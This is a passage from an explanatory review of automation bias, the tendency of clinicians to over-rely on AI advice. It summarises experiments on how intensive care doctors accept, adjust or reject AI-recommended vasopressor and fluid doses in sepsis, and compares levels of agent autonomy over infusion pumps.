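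Excluding rare treatments avoids that circularity, but it treats every unfamiliar option as dangerous. Raising the cutoff for how common a treatment must be moves the agent's advice closer to ordinary practice, so the agent is less likely to recommend something reckless but also less likely to find anything new. A cutoff low enough to allow a better way of treating sepsis will also allow some recommendations based on a few patients who happened to do well, and telling them apart requires new evidence, preferably from a trial.

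## Automation bias and how it is measured

Limits on the agent cannot stop every wrong dose, so some will reach a clinician who could reject them. Automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, makes the clinician less likely to do so. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong automated advice, and an omission error by failing to act because the automation gave no prompt.

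In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerized displays. They used the term for the errors people make when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement" for vigilantly seeking and processing information. That definition covers only errors, but a doctor who accepts every recommended dose without reading it has the same habit when all the doses are right, even though nobody notices. Defining the bias as giving automated advice too much weight includes those cases, but it requires knowing how much weight the evidence warrants. Nobody knows this exactly for advice on vasopressor doses, so most researchers have studied tasks with a known answer, such as reading X-rays or spotting a dangerous prescription.

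### One dose and its variations

Suppose a patient in septic shock is receiving noradrenaline at 0.10 µg/kg/min. The bedside monitor shows a mean arterial pressure of 72 mmHg, so the patient does not need a higher dose. But the agent's data feed has stalled on an old reading of 50 mmHg, so the agent recommends 0.30 µg/kg/min. The agent has a good record, and the doctor orders the increase despite being able to see both screens. This is automation bias, and the unnecessary increase is a commission error.

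If the readings are swapped, so that the monitor shows 50 and the agent still has 72, no prompt appears and the doctor leaves the pump alone. This is an omission error. If the screen had displayed "continue 0.10", the same inaction would count as a commission error, because the doctor would have followed wrong advice. The distinction is clearer for an alarm that stays silent until something goes wrong than for an agent that issues a dose every hour.

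Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, as when a doctor stops looking at the monitor because the system has been running smoothly. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), instead combine the two in a single model based on attention. In practice they overlap a lot, since a doctor who no longer looks at the monitor may follow incorrect advice and may also miss a problem when the system gives no advice.

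Some of what looks like automation bias may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears. If the doctor would have followed a colleague's suggestion of 0.30 at handover just as readily, automation was not the cause. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, with diagnostic advice that was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy about equally under either label. The radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI as worse, yet it influenced their diagnoses just as much. Reminding doctors that a recommendation comes from a machine may therefore achieve little.

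Suppose instead that the monitor had failed and the doctor had no other way to measure the pressure in time. No reading would contradict the agent's recommendation, and given the agent's record, 0.30 would be a reasonable choice. The patient would get the same wrong dose, but the doctor would have had good reason to trust the agent over their own judgment.

Doctors also make the opposite error and reject sound advice. Suppose the monitor also shows a pressure of 50, so the recommended 0.30 is right, but the doctor rejects it. If the doctor does so because the screen has produced thirty false prompts that night, the problem is alert fatigue. If the doctor would have accepted the same dose from a colleague, the problem is algorithm aversion, which is distrust of advice because software produced it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that ten of 57 studies described over-reliance or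 related biases. Others described clinicians who dismissed alerts, or who lost trust after seeing a system make mistakes even though it was performing as well as expected.

### From cockpits to prescriptions

Some of the early evidence came from pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false message from the aircraft's alerting system. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

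Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, tested 80 undergraduates on a simplified flying task. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Its users knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to more events, 88.7 compared with 83.7.

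Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) similarly noted in *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on health care, that clinical decision support usually improves performance overall but that people often fail to recognize the new errors it introduces. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both effects in the same people in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They had 120 Australian medical students enter prescriptions for nine imaginary patients, each with one clearly harmful medicine on their list. In some scenarios the software warned about that medicine, in others it warned about a safe one instead, and in the rest it gave no warnings.

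| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the harmful medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The instructions had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Every wrong alert both missed the real danger and raised a false one, which may have made these alerts unusually misleading.

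Outside the laboratory, computers that interpret electrocardiograms sometimes report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in people who do not have it. In a study described by *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of such cases, and 10% of them led to patients being given drugs they did not need for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

### Why people defer

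Saving effort is the most obvious reason for automation bias, but not the only one. A doctor can read a recommended dose in a second, but checking it means looking through the chart. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a mental handover, in which people pass a task to the automated system along with responsibility for it. But some people look at everything they need and still follow wrong advice, an effect that Lyell and colleagues mention from earlier experiments as "looking but not seeing". The pilots Mosier and colleagues studied also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. So even if a log shows that a doctor opened the right screen, the doctor may not have used the information on it.

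Divided attention probably contributes too. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do for most intensive care doctors. Lyell's students, however, did not show more automation bias when the researchers interrupted them or gave them more complicated patients. The interruption was a single dose calculation, so the result is weak evidence of how doctors would respond on a night with several unstable patients.

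People may also defer because the system seems to have authority. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who has heard that a new system diagnoses chest pain better than the average cardiologist. They suggest that overruling it may feel like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. That is plausible, but people can also defer to a system without thinking highly of it. Skitka's students guessed that the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

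Finally, a person who shares a task with a machine may feel less responsible for the result. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots more accountable, performance did not change significantly. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. If so, requiring doctors to sign for each dose will not necessarily make them check it.

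### Measuring influence and error

One way to measure automation bias is to have clinicians decide alone, show them the advice, let them decide again, and count how often they switch from a right decision to a wrong one. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerized diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions in 6% of cases. Other studies with this design report the overall change in accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists, whose accuracy rose by 3% with right advice and fell by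 7% with wrong advice.

These figures may be low because the doctors had already committed to an answer, which gave them something to compare the advice with. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement. An agent that displays its dose as soon as a doctor opens the screen could therefore have more influence than reversal studies suggest. The task also matters. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. Unlike the dermatologists, they were not specialists classifying images from their own field.

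A different approach compares error rates with wrong advice and with no advice, as Lyell and colleagues did. Many studies instead compare wrong advice with right advice, which exaggerates the harm. In the prescribing experiment, students missed the harmful medicine 69.5 percentage points more often with wrong alerts than with correct ones, but only 28.7 points more often than with no alerts. The 40.8-point difference between these figures is the benefit of correct alerts.

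Doses are numbers, so researchers can also measure how far the advice moves a doctor. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor would have given noradrenaline at 0.10 µg/kg/min, sees a recommendation of 0.30 and orders 0.25. The weight is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.75, so the doctor moved three quarters of the way to the recommended dose. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it. The measure is unreliable when the recommended dose is close to the initial one. If the agent recommends 0.11 and the doctor rounds up to 0.12, the weight is 2, and if the recommended and initial doses are equal, it is undefined. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 could come from doctors who all moved halfway or from a group in which half adopted the advice and half ignored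 it.

A high weight is not necessarily a bias. Suppose the doctor's doses typically miss the ideal by an amount d and the agent's by an amount a, that their errors are unrelated, and that neither tends to be too high or too low. If the doctor gives the agent weight w, the expected squared error is

w²a² + (1 − w)²d²

This is smallest when w = d² / (a² + d²). With d at 0.10 and a at 0.05, the best weight is 0.0100 / 0.0125 = 0.8, so the doctor who moved three quarters of the way gave the agent slightly too little weight. But if the monitor shows that the agent is using an old blood pressure reading, the best weight drops to about zero, and 0.75 is far too much. A weight of 0.75 can therefore reflect either good judgement or automation bias. Since nobody knows d or a for septic shock, researchers learn more by comparing the weight doctors give to sound advice with the weight they give to clearly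 unsafe advice. They can do this in simulated intensive care.

### Mammograms and a chatbot

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten ratings were right, which gave the supposed system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

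| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the advice was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also more likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was. The study cannot show how much of the error the advice caused, because some readers would have misjudged the same images unaided and, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, there was no comparison with radiologists working without AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence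 that expertise does not remove automation bias, but not of how often the bias occurs in a clinic.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors recruited in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive these recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

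Doctors given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, in 90.5% of cases against 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, so the effect in the three with errors was probably about twice as large. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters little that GPT-4o is now an old model.

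The training did not eliminate automation bias among these doctors. Sánchez notes that there was no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the training helped. There was also no group that worked without the chatbot, so the 14 points again combine the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge in 72 physicians.

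Sánchez's review also reports on omission errors and on the benefits of the same kind of software. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women, AI support increased the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. These results are compatible because readers can become worse at finding cancers the software misses while the whole programme finds more, as long as the software misses few.

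### When following the system is reasonable

It is tempting to conclude that deference is irrational. But Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argue that clinicians who rightly believe a system performs better than they do will predictably rely on it too much, and that in most cases this is not negligence. Their argument is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a doctor faces 1,000 decisions about whether to raise a vasopressor or hold it. The agent is right in 900 and the doctor alone would be right in 800, and their mistakes are unrelated:

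| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 720 | 180 |
| Agent wrong | 80 | 20 |

The doctor and the agent disagree in 260 cases, and the agent is right in 180 of them (69%). A doctor who knows only that they disagree should therefore follow the agent every time. This leads to 100 wrong decisions, compared with 200 for a doctor who always overrides the agent. But a doctor who always follows the agent catches none of its errors, so all 100 reach patients, including 80 that the doctor would have avoided working alone.

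The doctor can do better only by learning something about the particular case. Suppose that by spending a few minutes with the chart, the doctor finds the right answer in 85% of disagreements. Checking all 260 would still leave 59 errors, made up of 39 disagreements resolved wrongly and the 20 cases where doctor and agent made the same mistake. Whether avoiding 41 errors justifies 260 checks depends on how long each check takes and how much harm an error does. In the stalled-feed example, the check is a glance at the monitor, so skipping it is hard to defend.

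This problem gets harder as systems become more accurate. If the agent were right 99% of the time, the doctor would disagree with it 206 times in 1,000 and be right in only eight of those cases. Hardly any doctor would keep checking carefully at that rate, and it might be rational not to try. The agent's ten errors would then almost always go uncorrected.

In Skitka's experiment, it was sensible for students to use the aid because it raised their scores overall, but not to follow it when it contradicted the gauges, which were on the same screen and never wrong. Her figures imply that students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If people responded in the same way at other error rates, the aid would have raised scores as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five.

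Averages also don't show how severe the errors are. If an agent made 100 mistakes and a doctor made 200, but each of the agent's mistakes did three times as much harm, following the agent would do more harm overall. And if an agent does worse with recognizable groups of patients, it isn't sensible to defer to it equally for all patients.

The argument also depends on the agent deciding better than the doctor, and no prospective trial of an RL system in intensive care has shown this for fluids or vasopressors. A doctor may still believe it because the hospital has installed the system, and the outcomes of individual patients may do little to correct that belief.

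## How intensive care doctors respond to AI dosing advice

Researchers have used written cases, recorded patients and a mannequin to test how intensive care doctors respond to AI dosing advice. The doctors refused most of the plainly dangerous doses. But the advice also influenced the doses they chose themselves, and they seem to do less well when an error is harder to see.

### Advice on written cases

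In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues showed 86 intensive care doctors patient data on a computer and asked them to set doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. Each doctor chose doses for 16 patients, the first four for practice. For the other 12, the screen showed the data alone or with one of three additions: the spread of doses other clinicians had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how far each addition shifted the dose.

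| Shown with the patient's data | Shift in fluid (mL/h) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other clinicians' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI's advice but not when they saw other clinicians' doses. The measured shifts probably overstate the influence of both, because the researchers counted a difference in either direction as positive, so chance differences between groups of doctors made the shifts look larger. Even if the advice caused only a third of the 90 mL, that would add up to about 700 mL over a day.

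Doctors who liked the idea of AI did not choose doses noticeably closer to its advice than other doctors did. Doctors' doses became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than they would usually give, but more varied when it was higher. Perhaps some doctors were willing to raise their doses on the AI's advice and others were not.

The study cannot show how much of this influence was automation bias, because nobody knows whether the AI Clinician's doses were better than the doctors' own.

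### Taking part of the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, looked at the reasoning behind such decisions. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, gave it an interface called AI Clinician Explorer, and asked 24 intensive care clinicians, 15 of them senior doctors, to think aloud while choosing treatment for four patients from existing records. For each patient, the clinicians could raise, lower or maintain the doses of fluid and vasopressor. The researchers chose moments when the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

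Participants made the same choice as the AI on both treatments in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and 33% when they did not. That difference amounts to two decisions in 24, which could easily be chance. But the averages concealed four ways of using the advice:

- Seven participants ignored it throughout.
- Two accepted at least part of it every time.
- Three either adopted a recommendation whole or rejected it, depending on how sure they felt.
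- Twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. They took the advice on one treatment but not the other, changed the dose, or put off part of the plan until they had seen how the patient responded.

Participants negotiated more often when the patient looked stable. One participant, undecided between fluid and the recommended vasopressor, called the choice "a coin toss anyway" and followed the software.

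An agent chooses its fluid and vasopressor doses together, so changing one of them creates a combination it did not recommend, although this seems a sensible way to use imperfect advice. One participant, for example, began by following a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then decided to add fluid after noticing that the patient had received none. Off-policy evaluation scores only the whole policy, so it cannot predict the result of following part of it.

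Sivaraman and colleagues have since tested whether partial acceptance leads to better decisions. Their 2026 experiment followed their check of 6,928 patient records and included 228 critical care physicians in the United States. The software, which was not an RL agent, found the 100 recorded patients most similar to the current one and recommended the treatment after which the fewest had died. The researchers chose six complex cases, and five specialists rated every possible treatment without seeing the software's advice. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

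The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice and withheld the advice on one case, so that they could also measure unaided decisions. The last column of the table estimates how often physicians would have chosen an optimal treatment if they had always followed the advice:

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
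| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The physicians clearly did not follow the single recommendation blindly, or they would have scored close to 31.8%. It is less certain that the recommendation helped them, because the improvement over 47.1% was not statistically significant. Some wrote that the AI had made them reconsider the case, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

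Physicians also showed signs of automation bias. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly different when the advice was poor. In those cases, many physicians avoided a poor choice by picking a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan, since neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than distant ones.

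That result implies that the poor advice was often only one step away from a good decision, so moving partway towards it did little harm and sometimes helped. Advice to give a grossly wrong dose could do more harm, even if doctors only partly followed it.

The researchers had expected physicians to think more independently when given a list of treatments to avoid. But when the list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose them in only 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without advice. This suggests that wrongly advising physicians against a treatment can influence them as much as wrongly recommending one.

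### Safe and unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, moved the test to a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a screen for the AI. An experimenter played the bedside nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. In each trial, the doctor examined the patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, then saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

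The researchers made up the recommendations themselves, so they knew which ones were meant to be dangerous. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for totals of 152 and 76. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure.

| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
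|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the automatic dose | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in the doctor's fluid dose (mL/h) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in the doctor's vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Doctors would have stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe doses and asked for a second opinion on another seven, for a total of 92%. They would have allowed the other six without asking for help.

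In their summary, Festor and colleagues compare this 92% with the 29% for safe doses, but only the 92% includes doses that doctors escalated. Doctors had also asked for a second opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, so a request does not prove that they had noticed a dangerous dose. Comparing 83% with 29% is fairer, and the difference is still large.

Junior doctors (under five years in intensive care) asked for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Counting these requests, the juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe doses and the seniors 91%. The juniors' figure depends on a senior colleague being available and spotting the error. In the simulation, doctors only had to tell the experimenter that they wanted help.

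The doses doctors chose are less reassuring. Festor and colleagues found that how far doctors moved towards the recommended dose (the weight of advice) did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, although doctors should give clearly unsafe advice almost no weight.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that the final vasopressor doses of 19 of the same doctors were on average 0.04 µg/kg/min away from the safe recommendations and 0.30 away from the unsafe ones. If the average changes in the table were all towards the advice, doctors closed about 0.01 of an original gap of 0.05 when the advice was safe and about 0.08 of an original gap of 0.38 when it was unsafe, or roughly a fifth of the gap in each case. This estimate is crude because it combines averages from different numbers of doctors, but it fits the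 finding that the weights were similar.

A doctor can therefore refuse a dose and still be influenced by it. Someone who meant to give 0.10 µg/kg/min and sees a recommendation of 0.48 may reject it as dangerous and then order 0.18, which would not look alarming on its own. Festor and colleagues found, however, that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which might also catch some of these smaller errors.

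In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to talk the doctor out of stopping the dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to allowing it. With so few cases, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 18%. All the doctors had just declared their decision aloud, which may have made them reluctant to reverse it. At a real bedside, a nurse might instead urge the doctor to turn the machine off.

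### Explanations and where doctors looked

Most of the doctors in the simulation wore eye-tracking glasses, but only 19 of the 38 produced usable data. They fixed their eyes on the AI screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe (an average of 962 times) than when it was safe (704 times). They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after an unsafe recommendation.

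The doctors had examined the patient a few minutes earlier, before choosing their own dose, so this does not mean that they ignored the patient. Failing to look at the monitor would be more serious if a doctor saw the recommendation before examining the patient.

The screen also showed four explanations:

- how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
- the predicted effect of the dose on short-term mortality
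- the five measurements that had influenced the recommendation most
- the three past patients who had influenced it most

Designers hope that explanations of this kind will help doctors spot bad advice. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference. Doctors rated the explanations fairly useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more.

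As the table of dose shifts shows, adding an explanation to the AI Clinician's advice did not increase its influence. In the think-aloud study, participants rated the advice as more useful and felt more confident when it listed the measurements behind the recommendation, but they did not agree with it more often. The increase in confidence may partly reflect practice, because every participant saw the plain advice before the explanations.

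Explanations can also fail when they reveal the AI's fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized study of diagnosis in which some of the AI models were biased. Clinicians' accuracy fell with these models even though the explanations showed that they relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

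With dosing advice, part of the trouble may be that the explanations don't justify the dose. In Nagendran's 2023 experiment, the explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the typical patient in the AI Clinician's chosen state. A doctor could see from this why the software grouped the patient with certain others, but not why the recommended dose was right for that group. For the 848 mL recommendation that Ji and colleagues found, a list of normal blood results would have been accurate but useless, because the doctor needed to know that the recommendation was based on six patients.

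One display in AI Clinician Explorer came closer to this. It ranked five possible treatments and coloured each according to how often clinicians had given it to similar patients. One participant dropped a plan to restart a vasopressor after seeing how few others would have done so. The display might make doctors wary of a rare and poorly supported dose, but it might also put them off a rare dose that is better than the usual one. Some participants worried that beginners would learn other people's mistakes from it. The study did not test whether the display helped anyone catch an unsafe recommendation.

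### The rates on a working unit

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, far more than any hospital would accept. Suppose instead that 50 of an agent's 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At the rates Festor and colleagues measured, doctors would let 8 or 9 of the unsafe doses through and stop about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Only 13% of the doses they stopped would be unsafe, compared with 59% in the simulation. If every request for a second opinion also led to a rejection, 4 unsafe doses would get through.

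Stopping a safe dose does little harm if the doctor replaces it with another safe one, but it takes time and loses any advantage the agent's dose had. If the agent proposed a dose every hour, a doctor applying the same standard would stop about 23 doses in a patient's first three days, about 20 of them unnecessarily.

A better agent would not necessarily remove these objections, because doctors disagree so much with one another. Before seeing any advice, the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data chose fluid doses that differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 mL an hour, so any dose the agent recommends will be far from what some doctors want.

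Doctors who kept stopping safe doses would probably become less strict, and they would then miss more of the unsafe ones. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how many. It treats each judgement as a noisy impression of danger, and the doctor stops the dose if the impression is stronger than some threshold. If impressions of safe and unsafe doses follow bell curves of equal width, the 83% and 29% determine how far apart the curves are. From this one can calculate what happens when doctors raise the threshold:

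| Share of safe doses stopped | Safe doses stopped (of 950) | Unsafe doses let through (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 29%, as in the simulation | about 275 | 8 or 9 |
| 15% | about 143 | 16 |
| 5% | about 48 | 28 |

The last two rows are calculations based on the assumption that doctors get no better at telling safe doses from unsafe ones. If so, doctors who objected to only one safe dose in 20 would miss more than half of the dangerous ones. Experience with a particular agent might improve their judgement, especially if its errors followed a pattern. But if gross errors were rare, doctors would have few chances to learn to recognise them.

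### Why doctors catch some errors and miss others

A 2026 preprint on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain and nerve conditions, found much worse results. As Hudes describes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, 225 physicians read case descriptions with AI advice attached. When the advice was deliberately steered towards a harmful choice, 49.4% of the targeted decisions were harmful, compared with 2.0% when it was not. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

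The 49.4% is not directly comparable with the 17%, because it counts harmful choices that physicians made themselves, whereas the 17% counts unsafe doses that doctors in Festor's study would have let a machine give. The figure of two in 225 may also understate how many physicians disagreed with the advice, since they avoided the harmful choice about half the time and many may have done so without suspecting that anyone had tampered with it. Even so, the preprint gives little reason to assume that doctors would stop 83% of dangerous recommendations in other settings.

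The size of the error is probably the main reason for these differences. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses because experts can agree that those are unsafe, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the stopping rate. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, where the poor advice was often close to a good decision, physicians showed no clear sign of following it less than good advice. The 83% stopping rate therefore applies to gross misdosing. An agent that orders 25 mL too much fluid every hour is well within the range over which doctors differ, so they have no obvious reason to stop it more often than they stopped safe doses, which was 29% of the time.

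Doctors' expectations also matter. Before the simulation, the researchers told them that the AI had done well on past data but had never been tested prospectively. For every patient, they asked the doctors whether they would stop the dose, which itself reminded them that it might need stopping. The doctors also knew that their answers and, in many cases, their eye movements were being recorded. In real use, an agent might run for weeks without an obvious error, and nobody would be there to ask doctors whether they would stop the dose.

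Experience may protect some doctors from following wrong AI advice, but the evidence from diagnosis is mixed. Columbia DBMI describes a study in which physicians' accuracy did not fall when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to the AI more. Yet in the trial covered by NEJM Clinician, physicians with AI training did worse when researchers inserted errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. Festor's study was too small to show whether senior doctors are better than juniors at stopping an unsafe dose.

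Doctors in the simulation were also under no time pressure. The 19 with eye-tracking data spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient. At that pace, a doctor responsible for 12 patients would need 65 minutes to deal with one hour's recommendations. Doctors who already knew their patients would be quicker. Those given written cases took about 80 seconds per case in Nagendran's experiment and a median of 106 seconds in the 2026 one. But even at 106 seconds each, 12 patients would take up 21 minutes of every hour. None of these experiments made doctors weigh the advice while another patient was deteriorating, so they cannot show how many unsafe doses doctors would fail to stop on a busy night.

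In the dosing experiments, doctors made one decision per patient, while a real agent would keep issuing doses. Repetition could help doctors catch a gross error, because they would see the blood pressure respond. Several participants in the think-aloud study said they would not commit to a riskier treatment for the AI Clinician's full four hours, and one would have checked the effect of a dose of fluid within an hour or two. Repetition would help less with a small error, such as the extra 25 mL an hour, and each time doctors missed it, the correction would be delayed further.

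## What changes when the system acts without approval

In the experiments on dosing advice, a wrong dose could reach a patient only if a doctor ordered or approved it. If a hospital connects an RL agent directly to an infusion pump, the agent can change the dose while the doctor is with someone else. The doctor then has to notice and reverse a bad treatment instead of declining to start it. No known trial has let an RL agent do this in intensive care, so the evidence comes from simpler controllers, other medical work and laboratory tasks.

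### Four degrees of authority

An agent can have four degrees of authority over a pump:

- **Advise.** The agent displays a dose, and a clinician who agrees with it enters it.
- **Act after approval.** The agent prepares the change, and the pump makes it once a clinician confirms.
- **Act unless vetoed.** The agent announces the change, and the pump makes it after a set delay unless someone stops it.
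- **Act alone within limits.** The agent changes the dose without asking, inside bounds that staff or the manufacturer have set.

An agent that advises or waits for approval is still an advisory system, while the other two arrangements are forms of autonomous control. The AI Clinician's developers present it as an adviser, but they have also examined how the ethics of such a system depend on its level of autonomy, according to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*.

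The patient from the earlier example is on noradrenaline at 0.10 µg/kg/min and has a mean arterial pressure of 72 mmHg, but the agent's data feed has stalled on an old reading of 50. The agent calls for a dose of 0.30, and the doctor is busy, so nobody responds. In this example, a veto has to come within five minutes, and an agent acting alone may raise the dose by at most 0.05 µg/kg/min each hour. The last column shows what would happen if nobody responded and the pressure really were 50.

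| Authority | Dose if nobody responds | If the 50 is false | If the 50 is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Stays at 0.10 | No harm | Low pressure continues |
| Act after approval | Stays at 0.10 | No harm | Low pressure continues |
| Act unless vetoed | 0.30 after five minutes | Pressure soon rises too high | Full treatment after five minutes |
| Act alone within limits | 0.15 at once, 0.30 after three hours | Pressure rises too high more slowly | Some treatment at once, full dose after three hours |

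Advice and approval lead to the same result when nobody responds, but the results may differ when a doctor responds without much thought. Approving a dose takes one tap, while following advice means entering the dose by hand, which gives the doctor another moment to notice that 0.30 is three times the current rate.

### Why autonomy might delay correction

The argument that autonomy makes errors last longer has four steps:

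1. Under autonomous control, a dose goes ahead if the clinician does nothing.
2. People who supervise automation notice less than people who do the work themselves, and they lose practice.
3. Harm in intensive care builds up within minutes or hours.
4. The same agent error therefore does more damage than it would under an advisory system.

The table supports step 1, but its last column shows that an advisory system leaves an inadequate dose running when a patient deteriorates and nobody responds. This situation doesn't seem rare, given how often clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated in the records that Festor and colleagues examined. The safer default depends on how often the agent's changes are wrong, how often the existing dose is wrong, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

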